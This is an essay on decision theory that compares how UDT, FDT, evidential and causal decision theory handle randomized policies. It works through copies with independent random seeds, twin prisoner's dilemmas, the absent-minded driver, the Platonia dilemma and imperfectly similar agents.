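Suppose the copies in the game of differing have independent three-bit seeds, and one copy's seed is 011. Let k be the number of the other seven seeds on which the algorithm returns A. If it also returns A on 011, p is (k + 1)/8, and if it returns B, p is k/8. The copy wants p as close as possible to one half, so if it knows k, it should return A when k is 3 or less and B when k is 4 or more. But if it thinks each of the other seeds is equally likely to lead to A or to B, its two options have the same value, and it breaks the tie alphabetically by returning A. A copy with any other seed does the same. The resulting policy ignores the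 seed and always returns A, so p is 1 and the copies never win.

Under UDT1.1, the agent compares all 256 mappings from three-bit seeds to acts. Seventy of them return A on exactly four of the eight seeds, and each of these wins half the time. If the copies' seeds are independent, the copies don't need to pick the same mapping.

The twin prisoner's dilemma doesn't expose the problem, at least for an agent who is properly updateless. Suppose the twins receive independent ten-bit seeds. If the algorithm returns "defect" on one seed, the agent gains $1,000 when she receives that seed and loses $1,000,000 when her twin does. Each has a chance of 1 in 1,024, so cooperating on that seed is better, whatever the algorithm does on the others. The same is true of every seed, so choosing seed by seed gives the same answer here as choosing the whole mapping.

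If she also updates on her seed, and thinks her choice doesn't affect a twin with a different seed, she defects. Defecting gains her $1,000 for certain, and she expects it to lose her $1,000,000 only in the 1 case in 1,024 where the twin has the same seed, an expected loss of about $977. With nine-bit seeds the expected loss would be about $1,953, and she would cooperate. The length of a random string can't be a good reason to cooperate or defect. The calculation goes wrong because it treats the twins' choices as dependent only when their seeds match, even though the twins share the whole mapping from seeds to actions.

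### Does FDT have the same gap?

The rule that Yudkowsky and Soares publish has the same form as UDT1. On observation x, the agent chooses the act a that maximizes

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)),

where V is her utility, P is her probability distribution and G is a graph of what depends on what. A follower of causal decision theory responds to a new observation by conditioning on it. A follower of FDT responds by intervening on a different variable. With label 1 she sets the variable for her function's output on "1", and with label 2 she sets the one for its output on "2".

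When she sets the output on "1", she also has to assume something about the output on "2". If G leaves that output unchanged, she has to rely on her beliefs about it, which puts her in the same position as a UDT1 agent. If G makes it change to match, she expects to lose whichever act she picks. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* raises the general problem of whether, when we suppose that FDT gave a different output for one decision problem, we may hold fixed its output for another. If we may not, the theory will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. Because two different seeds are two different inputs, this question comes up every time an agent tosses a coin.

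Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer to iterate over policies, which closes most of this gap. The natural way to do this is to add a variable to the graph whose values are complete mappings, put the outputs on every observation downstream of it, and intervene on that variable. In the labelled game, the agent then compares the same four mappings as under UDT1.1. Schwarz's question no longer arises for the inputs that the mapping covers, because the mapping specifies the output on each of them and leaves nothing to hold fixed. The agent can cover randomizing too, without a new principle, by counting her seed among her observations.

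The policy version still has FDT's older difficulty with impossible suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They reject it because Newcomb's predictor has studied the function she actually uses. To get the right answer, she would have to imagine the predictor responding as if her actual function behaved like the alternative, which is the supposition she was trying to avoid. An agent who compares mappings has the same problem, because her twin runs her actual function and she has to imagine that function implementing a mapping it doesn't implement. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek treats the need for a theory of such suppositions as a challenge to FDT, separate from the complaint that its advice is counterintuitive.

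### Rival places to put the dependence

In the game of differing, a follower of causal decision theory treats the probability q that the other copy chooses A as fixed. She wins with probability 1 − q if she chooses A and with probability q if she chooses B. If q is one half, every policy looks equally good to her, so she has no reason to prefer a fair coin. If she thinks q is 0.6, she chooses B for certain. Her copy has the same belief about her and also chooses B, so they lose.

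The causal theorist and the follower of FDT agree, however, that the draws from the twins' separate coins are uncorrelated once their common cause is fully specified. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* states the assumptions behind the graphs that causal theorists use. When two variables are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause, and a complete specification of their common causes removes the correlation. For the twins, the common cause is whatever gave them the same procedure, and a complete specification of it includes the probability of cooperating. The two sides disagree about whether the agent, when she deliberates, may treat the common cause as something she is setting.

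Barnett proposes a compromise, policy-based causal decision theory, which keeps the causal notion of dependence but makes the policy the object of choice. Barnett's reason is that predictors and simulations respond to how the agent would act. If the policy causes both copies' behaviour, an agent who intervenes on the policy gets the values in the table above. So one can place the dependence at the policy without accepting FDT's logical suppositions.

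An evidential decision theorist can also evaluate policies, by asking how good it would be to learn that she had settled on a given one. For exact copies, this gives the same values again. The results differ if she evaluates her acts instead. Suppose the twins in the original dilemma have the same probability of cooperating, and she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Her estimate of the chance that her twin cooperates rises to 2/3 if she cooperates and falls to 1/3 if she defects. Cooperating is then worth about $666,667 and defecting about $334,333, so she cooperates.

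This connection weakens as she learns about the distribution. If she has already watched 1,000 draws from it, half of them cooperative, one more act changes the twin's chance of cooperating by only 1 part in 1,003. That is worth $997, less than the $1,000 she gets by defecting. She no longer has a reason to cooperate, even though the twin is exactly as similar to her as before. For a policy chooser, the value of p doesn't depend on how much she already knows about p.

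Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build a general theory of learning agents on evidential reasoning of this kind. Their agent considers many possible "universes", each of which combines a policy for the agent with an environment that may contain other agents. It doesn't know which universe it is in, so it is also uncertain which policy it is running, and its own acts are evidence about both. If the universes are deterministic, supposing that it does A rules out every universe in which it does B, so the agent acts as if its actions decided which universe it lives in. It can cooperate with an exact copy because, in every universe it considers possible, either both cooperate or neither does. If the universes contain chance, an act usually rules none of them out and only makes some more probable.

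The strength of the connection has an exact measure in their framework. For a universe with policy π and environment ν, the degree of functional similarity is

log [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ],

where w is the agent's prior probability, and the average over universes is the mutual information between policy and environment. To take a simple case, suppose there are two equally likely universes. In one, both copies choose A with probability 0.9, and in the other both do so with probability 0.1. The measure is log(0.5/0.25), or one bit. If the agent chooses A, the first universe becomes 90% likely, and the chance that its copy chooses A rises from 0.5 to 0.82. If the agent knew from the start which universe it was in, the measure would be zero and its act would tell it nothing new about the copy.

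Meulemans and colleagues prove that when policy and environment are independent in the agent's prior, it behaves like a conventional agent that regards itself as separate from the world. So an agent that knows its randomized policy precisely has no evidential reason to cooperate with its copy. The theory links the copies through the policy, as FDT does, but the agent uses the link only while it is unsure what the policy is. The theory has the advantage of avoiding impossible suppositions, because the agent conditions on acts it considers possible. Whether this advantage outweighs the limitation depends on whether one thinks an agent that has settled on a distribution, and knows it, should still regard the distribution as its own to choose.

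### What counts as the same function?

The argument so far assumes that two copies run the same function. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, denies that there is always a fact about this. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that prints a minus sign exactly when the first does not. The two compute different functions if the sign has its usual meaning abroad, but if the convention there is reversed, they compute the same function and write the answers differently. Each machine is physically the same in both cases. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation, and that FDT's advice depends on it too.

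Randomness makes this harder to dismiss. Suppose both copies in the game of differing receive the same number u. One chooses A when u is below one half and B otherwise, and the other does the reverse. We could say that they run opposite functions on the same seed, or that they run the same function on mirrored seeds because the wiring in the second room changes u to 1 − u before the function receives it. Both descriptions fit what the copies actually do, and the copies always win. But the descriptions have different implications for what would happen if the agent's function returned A on every seed. Under the first, the other copy would return B on every seed and they would still win. Under the second, the other copy would also return A and they would lose. To use FDT, the agent has to decide whether the reversal is part of the function or part of the wiring.

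Whether the function fixes the draws also depends on where the seed comes from. Many computer programs get their "random" numbers by applying a fixed formula to a starting value, called the seed. If the formula and the seed are both part of the copies' shared program, the function fixes the draws, and two copies given the same input will always match. The premise that luck lies outside the function is then false, and the copies win nothing in the game of differing. If each copy takes its seed from a local clock instead, the draws can differ. An agent who knows only that she and her twin both "randomize" doesn't know whether their draws can differ.

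Behaviour is also weaker evidence about a twin that randomizes. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability one half. An exact copy of her would do the same. So would a reversed copy, which cooperates with probability 1 − p whenever she cooperates with probability p, and so would a stranger with a fair coin. If the coins are independent, she could not tell the three apart from any record of their acts, however long. In the original twin dilemma, she should cooperate for certain with the exact copy and defect against the other two. To tell which she faces, she would need to examine how the other agent works or see what it does when her own probability is not one half.

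Meulemans and colleagues use mutual information as their measure, which avoids part of MacAskill's objection. Relabeling the outputs doesn't change mutual information, so the foreign calculator would count as fully connected to the ordinary one on either reading of the minus sign. But they acknowledge in a footnote that it measures any coupling in the agent's beliefs, whatever produced it. An agent who relied on it alone couldn't distinguish a twin from a lesion that happens to correlate with her policy. Yudkowsky and Soares introduced subjunctive dependence to draw that distinction.

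A defender of FDT could instead adopt the dependence functions of Cooper and colleagues, and ask only how the other agent's probabilities would change with the deciding agent's probability p. An exact copy then has the function F(p) = p, a reversed copy has F(p) = 1 − p, and a stranger has a constant function. The function specifies precisely what the deciding agent needs to know, and she can have ordinary uncertainty about it. But this approach doesn't determine which function is correct, and at p = 1/2 all three have the same value.

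## When does randomizing beat every fixed action?

In the original twin dilemma, the best policy is to cooperate for certain, and tossing coins only loses the twins money. Decision theorists would expect this, because randomizing rarely helps. Suppose a woman has two job offers, worth 10 and 6 to her, and accepts the better one with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. Her policy is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. This is a weighted average of 10 and 6, so it can't exceed 10. As long as the offers don't depend on how she chooses, randomizing can't beat taking the better job.

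The same reasoning covers plans with many steps. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) point out in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* that an agent who draws a complete plan at random before she starts can't do better than the best plan she might draw, even if she will forget things along the way.

The argument can fail when an agent uses the same probability p more than once. Expected utility then usually contains p², so its graph is a curve, whose highest point can lie between 0 and 1 but doesn't have to. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, works through a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player $3 if both cooperate, $1 if both defect, $5 for defecting alone and nothing for cooperating alone. If both players cooperate with probability p, each expects 1 + 3p − p². This curve is still rising when p reaches 1, so cooperating with certainty is best.

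### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein give the best-known case in which randomizing beats every fixed action. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. To get home, he has to take the highway and turn off at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he can't turn back and spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

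If the driver can't randomize, he has two plans. "Exit" takes him off at the first exit, for a payoff of 0, and "continue" takes him to the motel, for a payoff of 1. Neither gets him home, because he would have to continue at the first exit and turn off at the second, and he can't tell them apart.

Now suppose that he continues with probability p at each exit, with a new draw each time:

- He turns off at the first exit with probability 1 − p and gets 0.
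- He continues once and then turns off with probability p(1 − p) and gets 4.
- He continues twice with probability p² and gets 1.

So EU(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p². The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where expected utility reaches its maximum of 4/3. Under this policy, he ends up in the disastrous area with probability 1/3, at home with probability 2/9 and at the motel with probability 4/9. Even flipping a fair coin at each exit gives an expected utility of 1.25, compared with 1 for the best fixed plan.

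Randomizing helps only if he draws separately at each exit. If he tosses one coin in the bar and obeys it at both exits, he either continues twice or turns off at the first exit. The expected payoff is then p, which reaches its maximum of 1 when he always continues.

With more exits, the expected utility contains higher powers of p. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with three exits, which pays 10 for turning off at the third and 1 for passing all of them. Its expected utility is 10p² − 9p³. The best policy is to continue with probability 20/27 (about 0.74). This policy is worth about 1.83, while the best fixed plan is still worth only 1.

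Piccione and Rubinstein don't let the driver use any outside device to keep track of where he is. He may toss a coin at an exit, but he may not move it to his other pocket to record that he has passed one. This restriction is a little artificial for a driver. It is more natural on a reading they credit to Isbell (1957), in which the decision maker is an organization whose many agents share the same interests and follow a single instruction. Copies in separate rooms fit this reading well, since they can't leave marks for each other.

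They were mainly interested in a puzzle about what the driver should think once he reaches an exit. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that he does reason differently there than in the bar, but not inconsistently. The calculation in the bar is not in dispute, and it is the one that matters for UDT. In a post also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Dai says that in problems like this one UDT is essentially the same as choosing the best plan at the start.

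Dai solves the problem by giving the algorithm S a separate random string at each exit. S computes that returning "exit" on one third of its possible inputs maximizes the average payoff over all pairs of strings, so it does that.

Binary strings of a fixed length can't be divided exactly into thirds, but the resulting loss is small. With three-bit strings, S can return "exit" on three of the eight, so p is 5/8 and the average payoff is about 1.328, compared with the ideal 1.333. To represent a driver who can't randomize, Dai leaves out the strings, and S can then earn at most 1.

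### One draw at the start or a new draw each time

An agent who makes several decisions can randomize in two ways. In a *mixed strategy*, she randomly picks a complete plan at the start and follows it throughout. In a *behavioural strategy*, she has a probability for each action in each situation, and randomly picks an action every time she acts. Decision points that she can't tell apart count as one situation, which game theorists call an *information set*. The driver's two exits form one information set.

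For most agents the difference has no effect on results. Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two kinds of strategy are equivalent for an agent with perfect recall, meaning one who never forgets what she has learned or done. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis, 2026) describes this equivalence as giving the same probabilities for all the ways the game can end. Instead of randomly choosing a whole plan in advance, the agent can randomly choose each step when she comes to it, with probabilities that depend on the earlier steps she remembers. Kuhn also showed that the equivalence requires perfect recall, according to *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026).

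When an agent forgets, the equivalence between mixed and behavioural strategies can fail in either direction. The absent-minded driver has a behavioural strategy that no mixed strategy can match, because a mixed strategy has him choose a complete plan at random in the bar, and none of those plans gets him home.

The opposite failure can occur when a woman hides a key in the left or right drawer in the morning, forgets which, and has time to open only one drawer in the evening. With a mixed strategy, she could toss a coin between "hide left, look left" and "hide right, look right", so that she uses each drawer half the time and always finds the key. No behavioural strategy does both. If she hides the key at random and then chooses a drawer by a separate toss, she finds it only half the time. But to follow the mixed strategy, she has to remember in the evening how the coin landed in the morning,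 which would tell her where the key is. Zheng and colleagues make the general point that using a mixed strategy implicitly requires memory, and they treat behavioural strategies as the natural choice for agents who forget.

The woman with the key gains nothing from randomizing, though, because the fixed plan "hide left, look left" never fails. Piccione and Rubinstein call an agent *absent-minded* if she can pass through the same information set twice in one run of events, as the driver does. They prove, again crediting Isbell, that if an agent isn't absent-minded, then for every behavioural strategy there is a fixed plan that does at least as well, even if she forgets things in other ways.

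The example of the hidden key shows why. Let a be the probability that she hides the key on the left and b the probability that she looks there. She finds it with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). If we hold a fixed, this is a straight line in b, so she can move b to 0 or to 1 without lowering her chance of finding the key. She can then do the same with a. This works whenever each probability is used at most once in any run of events, because no probability is ever squared. The driver uses the same probability at both exits, so he can't change it at one while holding it fixed at the other.

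Piccione and Rubinstein also prove a converse, that for any problem with absent-mindedness, one can choose payoffs so that some behavioural strategy beats every fixed plan. With other payoffs, a fixed plan may be best. For instance, if the motel were worth 3 to the driver, he should always continue.

### Which kind should UDT assume?

The LessWrong post *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (cousin_it, 2014) proposes treating many UDT problems as games with one player. If a problem involves several copies of the player, the modeller puts their decisions in sequence and groups the ones the player can't tell apart into information sets. The solution is the behavioural strategy with the highest expected utility.

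Scott Garrabrant objected that the post had assumed behavioural strategies. If a strategy is instead a distribution over complete plans, a lone player never has a reason to randomize, and the driver can't do better than 1. Garrabrant thought the choice between these two kinds of strategy would have to be settled empirically, by putting two copies of a person in identical situations, rewarding them for choosing differently, and seeing whether they ever did. He suspected that behavioural strategies might be unrealistic because they seem to need an agent that isn't deterministic.

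cousin_it replied that it seems reasonable to let the driver flip a coin at each exit. Garrabrant agreed, and explained where his doubt had come from. He had been thinking that a deterministic agent must give the same output in the same situation. But the two exits don't have to be the same situation. They only have to look the same to the driver, and a coin can land differently at each.

He still wanted to distinguish deterministic agents from randomizing ones, and said he didn't know which kind he was. If he were a deterministic machine, and a predictor simulated him and put a dollar in whichever of two boxes he wasn't going to pick, he could never get the dollar without an outside source of randomness. But he also pointed out that a randomizing UDT agent is just a deterministic one with a fair coin that it can flip as often as it likes without penalty.

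That last remark more or less settles the question for UDT, which doesn't have to assume either kind of strategy because it can treat the results of coin flips as inputs, as Dai does. The problem description must then specify whether the agent has a coin at each decision. The two participants ended up close to this view. The post keeps behavioural strategies as its default, and cousin_it remarked that a reader can remove the randomness, which made little difference in any of their toy problems except the driver's. Garrabrant suggested labelling the information sets where the player may randomize.

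He also mentioned a mixture of the two kinds that correlates the player's choices at indistinguishable points, and thought it would be useless to a lone player. He was right about correlation that comes from a draw made at the start. Each result of that draw gives the driver a behavioural strategy worth at most 4/3, so the average over all results can't be higher. But mirrored seeds would help. If the driver receives a random number u between 0 and 1 at the first exit and 1 − u at the second, and continues whenever his number is below one half, he gets home half the time and averages 2. The numbers would have to come from something outside him that can tell the exits apart, though.

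### The Platonia dilemma

Hofstadter described a case with many players in his *Scientific American* column in June 1983. An oil trillionaire called Platonia writes to twenty leading rational thinkers. Each may send a telegram within 48 hours. If exactly one does, the sender wins a billion dollars. Otherwise, nobody wins anything. The players may not try to identify or contact each other, and the winner must agree not to share the money.

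Hofstadter calls players "superrational" if they reason perfectly, know that the others do too, and take this into account. They expect to reach the same conclusion, much like twins who follow FDT. Nobody wins if they all conclude "send", because twenty telegrams arrive, or if they all conclude "don't send". But they can all conclude that each should roll a die and send a telegram with probability p.

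If N players each independently send with probability p, the probability that exactly one sends is Np(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹, because any of the N may be the sender and the other N − 1 must all hold back. This is highest at p = 1/N. For twenty players p is 1/20, and the group succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. Nobody sends about 36% of the time, and two or more do about 26% of the time. Each player has just under a 2% chance of winning, so their expected winnings are about $19 million.

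Once the group is large, its size hardly affects the probability of success. Two players succeed half the time, and as N grows the figure falls towards 1/e, just under 37%. Getting p wrong has a larger effect. The twenty players succeed only 27% of the time if each sends with probability 1/10, and about 31% of the time if each sends with probability 1/40.

A single roll that all twenty players saw and obeyed in the same way would be useless, since they would all send or all hold back. If they instead had numbers from 1 to 20, they could all follow the rule "send if you are number 1" and succeed every time. Before the numbers were assigned at random, each player's expected winnings under that rule would be $50 million.

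### Testing whether a coin will help

The formula for twins with any payoffs can be rewritten as a simple test for policies with two actions and two uses. Let a be the payoff if both uses lead to action A, d the payoff if both lead to B, and m the average of the two payoffs for different actions. Then

EU(p) = ap² + 2mp(1 − p) + d(1 − p)².

The weights p², 2p(1 − p) and (1 − p)² add up to 1, so EU(p) is a weighted average of a, m and d. If m is no larger than the better of a and d, no value of p can beat the better fixed action. If m is larger, shifting a small probability from the better action to the other always helps. If A is the better action and the agent shifts a small probability e to B, she gains about 2e(m − a), because a change in one use is far more likely than a change in both.

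For the driver, a is 1 for continuing twice and d is 0. The payoffs for different actions are 4 and 0, so their average, m, is 2. This is more than a or d, so he should randomize. If the motel were worth 2 or more, he should always continue. In the original twin dilemma, m is $500,500, which is less than the $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation, so the twins should always cooperate. If the payoff for defecting alone were $3,000,000, m would be $1,500,000, and the best policy would be to cooperate with a probability of about 0.75, which is worth about $1,125,000 to each twin. So FDT doesn't always tell exact twins to cooperate with certainty in a prisoner's dilemma.

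Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, use two identical self-driving taxis to show that randomizing can be better or worse than every fixed action. One group of people wants to go home and another wants to go to work. If the payoff is 2 when the taxis serve different groups and 1 when they serve the same one, the best shared policy is for each taxi to toss a fair coin, which averages 1.5. If both groups are so large that they need both taxis, the payoff is 1 when the taxis go to the same place and 0 otherwise. Fair coins are then the worst shared policy, with an average of 0.5.

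A fixed action can beat randomizing even when the best possible outcome requires different actions. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that each choose a, b or c. They earn 1 if all choose a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and nothing otherwise. If the robots have no way to pick which one chooses b, their best mix of b and c is for each to choose b with probability 1/10, which works about 39% of the time. The reward for one b and nine c's would have to be above 2.58 for this to beat choosing a, so they should all choose a.

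Emmons and colleagues tested how often a randomized policy is best by generating games with random payoffs that all players share. They varied the number of players and the number of actions from two to five, generated 100 games for each combination, and searched for the best single policy for all players to follow. The best policy they found was randomized in 36% to 60% of the games, depending on the combination. It was never randomized in games designed to give the highest payoffs when players choose matching actions.

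No quick test like the one above is known for large problems. Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note that finding the best policy for an agent who forgets is in general NP-hard, so nobody has a method that is guaranteed to stay fast as problems grow. The widely used commercial solver they tried failed on all but tiny examples.

The test also assumes that the draws are independent and that nothing distinguishes the copies. Randomizing can't help if the copies share a draw, and copies with labels can usually do better without it. For example, one taxi could always go home and the other always go to work, for a payoff of 2 every time. More generally, Emmons and colleagues consider games in which all players have the same payoff. They prove that if the best shared policy is randomized, then except in certain degenerate cases the players could improve on it by departing from it slightly in different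 directions. If one taxi goes home with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, the average payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.52. At least two players have to change, because no player can gain by changing alone.

In practice, something often does distinguish the copies. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) imagine a recommendation system that runs on many people's phones and has to find out what people like while out of contact with its developers for a day. It would learn very little by showing everyone the same content, so they conclude that it should randomize on each phone. That is right if the system can't tell the phones apart. But if it can read their serial numbers, a fixed rule that assigns content by serial number would produce as much variety, and the developers could choose exactly how many people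 see each item.

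## Do independent draws leave the dependence with no practical force?

Suppose two twins have each settled on cooperating with probability 0.7, and each uses her own random device. Whatever one twin draws, the other's chance of cooperating is still 0.7. Her act doesn't cause her twin's act and, given the distribution, it isn't evidence about it either. The payoffs depend only on what the twins do, not on their distributions. So, according to this objection, an agent has no more reason to cooperate with her twin than with a stranger who cooperates 70% of the time. Against the stranger, she should defect and take the extra $1,000.

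Some people have come close to this conclusion in discussing copies of a language model. The LessWrong post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment in which two instances of the model Kimi K2.6, with the same weights and prompt, each choose whether to give up one point so that the other gets two. They have effectively the same probability of cooperating, but their answers are drawn separately. Training scored each answer against others from the same group. If 90% of the group cooperate, a cooperating answer averages 0.8 points and a defecting one 1.8, so training reinforced defection. The post adds that, under EDT, an instance that knew its exact probability of cooperating should defect. Two commenters, one of whom generally prefers FDT, thought that FDT should probably recommend defection here too, and another pointed out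 that the answers are uncorrelated once the weights have fixed the probability. That explains the training result, because training compares answers given at the same probability. But an instance whose twin shares its probability p expects p points, so a higher p is better for both, and the average score fell as cooperation declined. FDT's advice should depend on whether an instance's reasoning helps to set that probability or the weights have already settled it.

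### Independence at a fixed probability

The objection correctly assumes that, at a fixed p, the correlation between the twins' draws is zero. Oesterheld similarly notes, in a footnote to *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, that seeing one agent cooperate should make us more confident that a similar agent will, but that we would find no correlation if we watched the two face the same decision repeatedly.

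But a record made at a single value of p can't show what happens when p changes. Suppose the twins play 1,000 rounds at p = 0.2 and then 1,000 rounds at p = 0.8. Within each half, their acts are uncorrelated. Over all 2,000 rounds, each twin cooperates about half the time, and both cooperate in about 34% of rounds, the average of 4% and 64%. Two unrelated players who each cooperated half the time would both cooperate in about 25%. The correlation over the whole record is about 0.36. The coins are still independent, and the extra agreement comes entirely from the twins changing p together.

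An agent choosing a policy needs to compare the first half of that record with the second. The objection instead compares rounds within one half, where p stays the same. Meulemans and colleagues likewise model the twin dilemma with a prior that puts almost all its weight on universes in which both players have the same policy, whether or not their acts match.

### What a percentage point is worth

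The agent expects $1,000,000q + $1,000(1 − p) if she cooperates with probability p and her twin with probability q. Raising p by 0.01 costs her $10 in expectation, because she is less likely to collect the $1,000 for defecting. If her twin is an exact copy, q also rises by 0.01, which adds $10,000 because she is more likely to get the $1,000,000 from her twin's cooperation. The net gain is $9,990 per percentage point, as in the earlier calculation.

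The correlation between the draws doesn't appear in this sum, and it isn't what makes cooperation worthwhile. Comparing the twin with a stranger who cooperates half the time whatever the agent decides shows this. Either of them might use a separate random device or receive the same random number u as the agent, who cooperates when u is below p. If they receive u, the twin also cooperates when it is below p, while the stranger cooperates when it is below one half.

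| Other player | Correlation between acts at p = 1/2 | Value to the agent of raising p by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact twin, separate draws | 0 | +$9,990 |
| Exact twin, same random number | 1 | +$9,990 |
| Stranger, separate draws | 0 | −$10 |
| Stranger, same random number | 1 | −$10 |

If the agent sets p to one half and shares her random number with the stranger, his act will match hers every time. She should still defect, because he will cooperate half the time whatever p she chooses. If she plays her twin instead and they draw separately, their acts will match no more often than chance would predict, but she should cooperate.

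In the original twin dilemma, the best policy is p = 1, under which both twins cooperate whatever their coins show. The twins act differently with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% at p = 1/2, 18% at p = 0.9, about 2% at p = 0.99 and zero at p = 1. So the objection applies only to policies that mix. It doesn't affect an agent's comparison of definite cooperation (p = 1) with definite defection (p = 0), because the twins are certain to act alike under either.

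This reply is stronger because the dependence can still matter when the best policy is randomized. In the version of the dilemma that pays $3,000,000 for defecting alone, the best probability of cooperating, p, is about 0.75, and the twins act differently in 37.5% of cases. At that point, raising p by 0.01 costs the agent about $15,000 through her own act and gains her about $15,000 through her twin's. The policy is best because these two amounts cancel. An agent who left out the second amount would see only a loss, so she would lower p and keep lowering it for the same reason until it reached zero. If her twin did the same, they would get $1,000 each instead of an expected $1,125,000 or so.

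### How strong does the dependence have to be?

Most people who resemble each other are not exact copies. Suppose the twin adopts the agent's distribution with probability c, and otherwise cooperates with a probability r that does not depend on the agent. Then q = cp + (1 − c)r. Raising p by 0.01 still costs the agent $10, and now gains her $10,000 × c through her twin. Cooperation pays if c is greater than 0.001, whatever r is.

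This threshold is equivalent to the 50.05% match rate at which cooperating with an unreliable opponent becomes better than defecting. If the agent is certain to cooperate and r is one half, the twin matches her with probability 0.5 + c/2, which is 50.05% when c is 0.001. The requirement looks like a slightly biased coin flip when expressed as a match rate, because a stranger flipping a fair coin would already match her half the time.

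The threshold is low because Yudkowsky and Soares made the twin's cooperation worth 1,000 times as much as the agent's own defection. Other versions have higher thresholds. In the game from *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, defecting gains a player 3 and the opponent's cooperation is worth 6, so c has to be above one half. An opponent who matches either act 80% of the time has a c of 0.6, only slightly above the threshold.

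Oesterheld uses a donation game adapted from Hofstadter's, in which 20 people receive the same letter. Replying "C" adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other 19, and replying "D" adds $5 to one's own. If all 20 cooperate with probability p, each expects 5(1 − p) + 38p = 5 + 33p dollars, which is $38 if they all cooperate for certain and $5 if they all defect. With imperfect copies, c must exceed 5/38, or about 0.13, for cooperating to have the higher expected payoff.

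Small differences between copies may hardly reduce c. Oesterheld imagines near copies where one has forgotten a childhood memory, another is better at basketball, and a third has received the letter in a different font. These differences don't affect how they reason about the game, so their choices should still be strongly linked. But Oesterheld doesn't expect real people to resemble each other that closely very often, and one person's reply to such a letter wouldn't make him nearly certain of the others' replies. Among people, I think the value of c matters much more in practice than whether each has a separate coin.

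Noise is another way for copies to be imperfect. Suppose that with probability 0.2, something goes wrong in each room and a fair coin replaces the twin's choice. A twin who has settled on p then cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. This is the formula that Cooper and colleagues use for a drugged Dorothea, but here the noise affects both twins, independently. Each expects

$1,000 + $999,000(0.8p + 0.1) = $100,900 + $799,200p.

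Raising p by 0.01 now costs $8 through the agent's own act and gains $8,000 through her twin's. The net gain is a fifth smaller than before, but cooperation is still the better choice. It remains better with any amount of noise short of replacing every choice, because the noise shrinks the cost and the benefit in the same proportion. If the policy is to cooperate, both twins cooperate only 81% of the time, but each still expects $900,100, compared with $100,900 if the policy is to defect.

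Randomizing deliberately doesn't weaken the dependence between exact copies. If one copy raises its probability of cooperating from 0.5 to 0.6, the other does too, just as it would if the first switched from defecting to cooperating.

With many copies, the results of changing p are easy to see. If N copies independently cooperate with probability p, the share that cooperates averages p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). At p = 0.7, this is about 32 percentage points for two copies, 10 for 20 copies, 4.6 for 100 and less than half a point for 10,000. If 10,000 copies changed p from 0.7 to 0.8, about 1,000 more would cooperate, though no copy could detect the change from her own draw. Chance would rarely move the total at either value of p by more than 100.

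This reliability depends on the draws being independent. If all the copies shared one draw, either all of them would cooperate or none would, and the standard deviation would stay at 46 percentage points however many there were. Mistakes the copies share don't average out either. If a misprint leads every copy to read 0.7 as 0.07, adding more copies won't correct the error.

The argument for cooperating applies even to just two twins, since they already have the expected payoffs calculated above. A larger group helps show whether the dependence has practical force, because someone who set the common policy for 10,000 copies could forecast the number of cooperators to within about 1%, even though they couldn't forecast any one copy's choice.

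### Where the objection is right

Some tasks need the copies' actual acts to match, and a common distribution can't guarantee that. For example, two copies are travelling to the same town, each with half of a map, and each can take the north road or the south road. The map is useless unless both halves arrive. A bandit who knows their policy, but not their draws, waits on one of the roads. If their policy is to take a particular road, the bandit waits there and they fail. If each tosses her own fair coin, both take the unguarded road a quarter of the time, which is the best that any policy with independent draws can do. If they obey a single coin, their draws always agree and they succeed half the time.

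The objection is also right if the agent's deliberation doesn't set her twin's probability. Suppose two sisters grew up with a habit of cooperating 70% of the time. One acts from habit, while the other works out what to do. The habitual sister will cooperate with probability 0.7 whatever the other concludes, so c is zero and the thoughtful sister gains $1,000 by defecting. FDT also recommends defecting, because the habitual sister isn't running the function the thoughtful one is computing. Their choices may have followed the same distribution for years, with independent draws, but that gives the thoughtful sister no reason to cooperate now.

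It can be hard to tell whether a probability is fixed in this way. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a player in the donation game takes her postcard to the post office. The postal worker, who can predict the replies almost perfectly, tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. If she takes that as given, she expects $2 from cooperating and $7 from defecting, so she changes her reply to "D". But the postal worker tells every player what to expect from the others, and they all reason as she does. If they all defect on hearing a bad forecast, the forecast comes true and they get about $5 each. If they had all decided beforehand to ignore the forecast, the postal worker would have predicted cooperation and they would have got $38 each.

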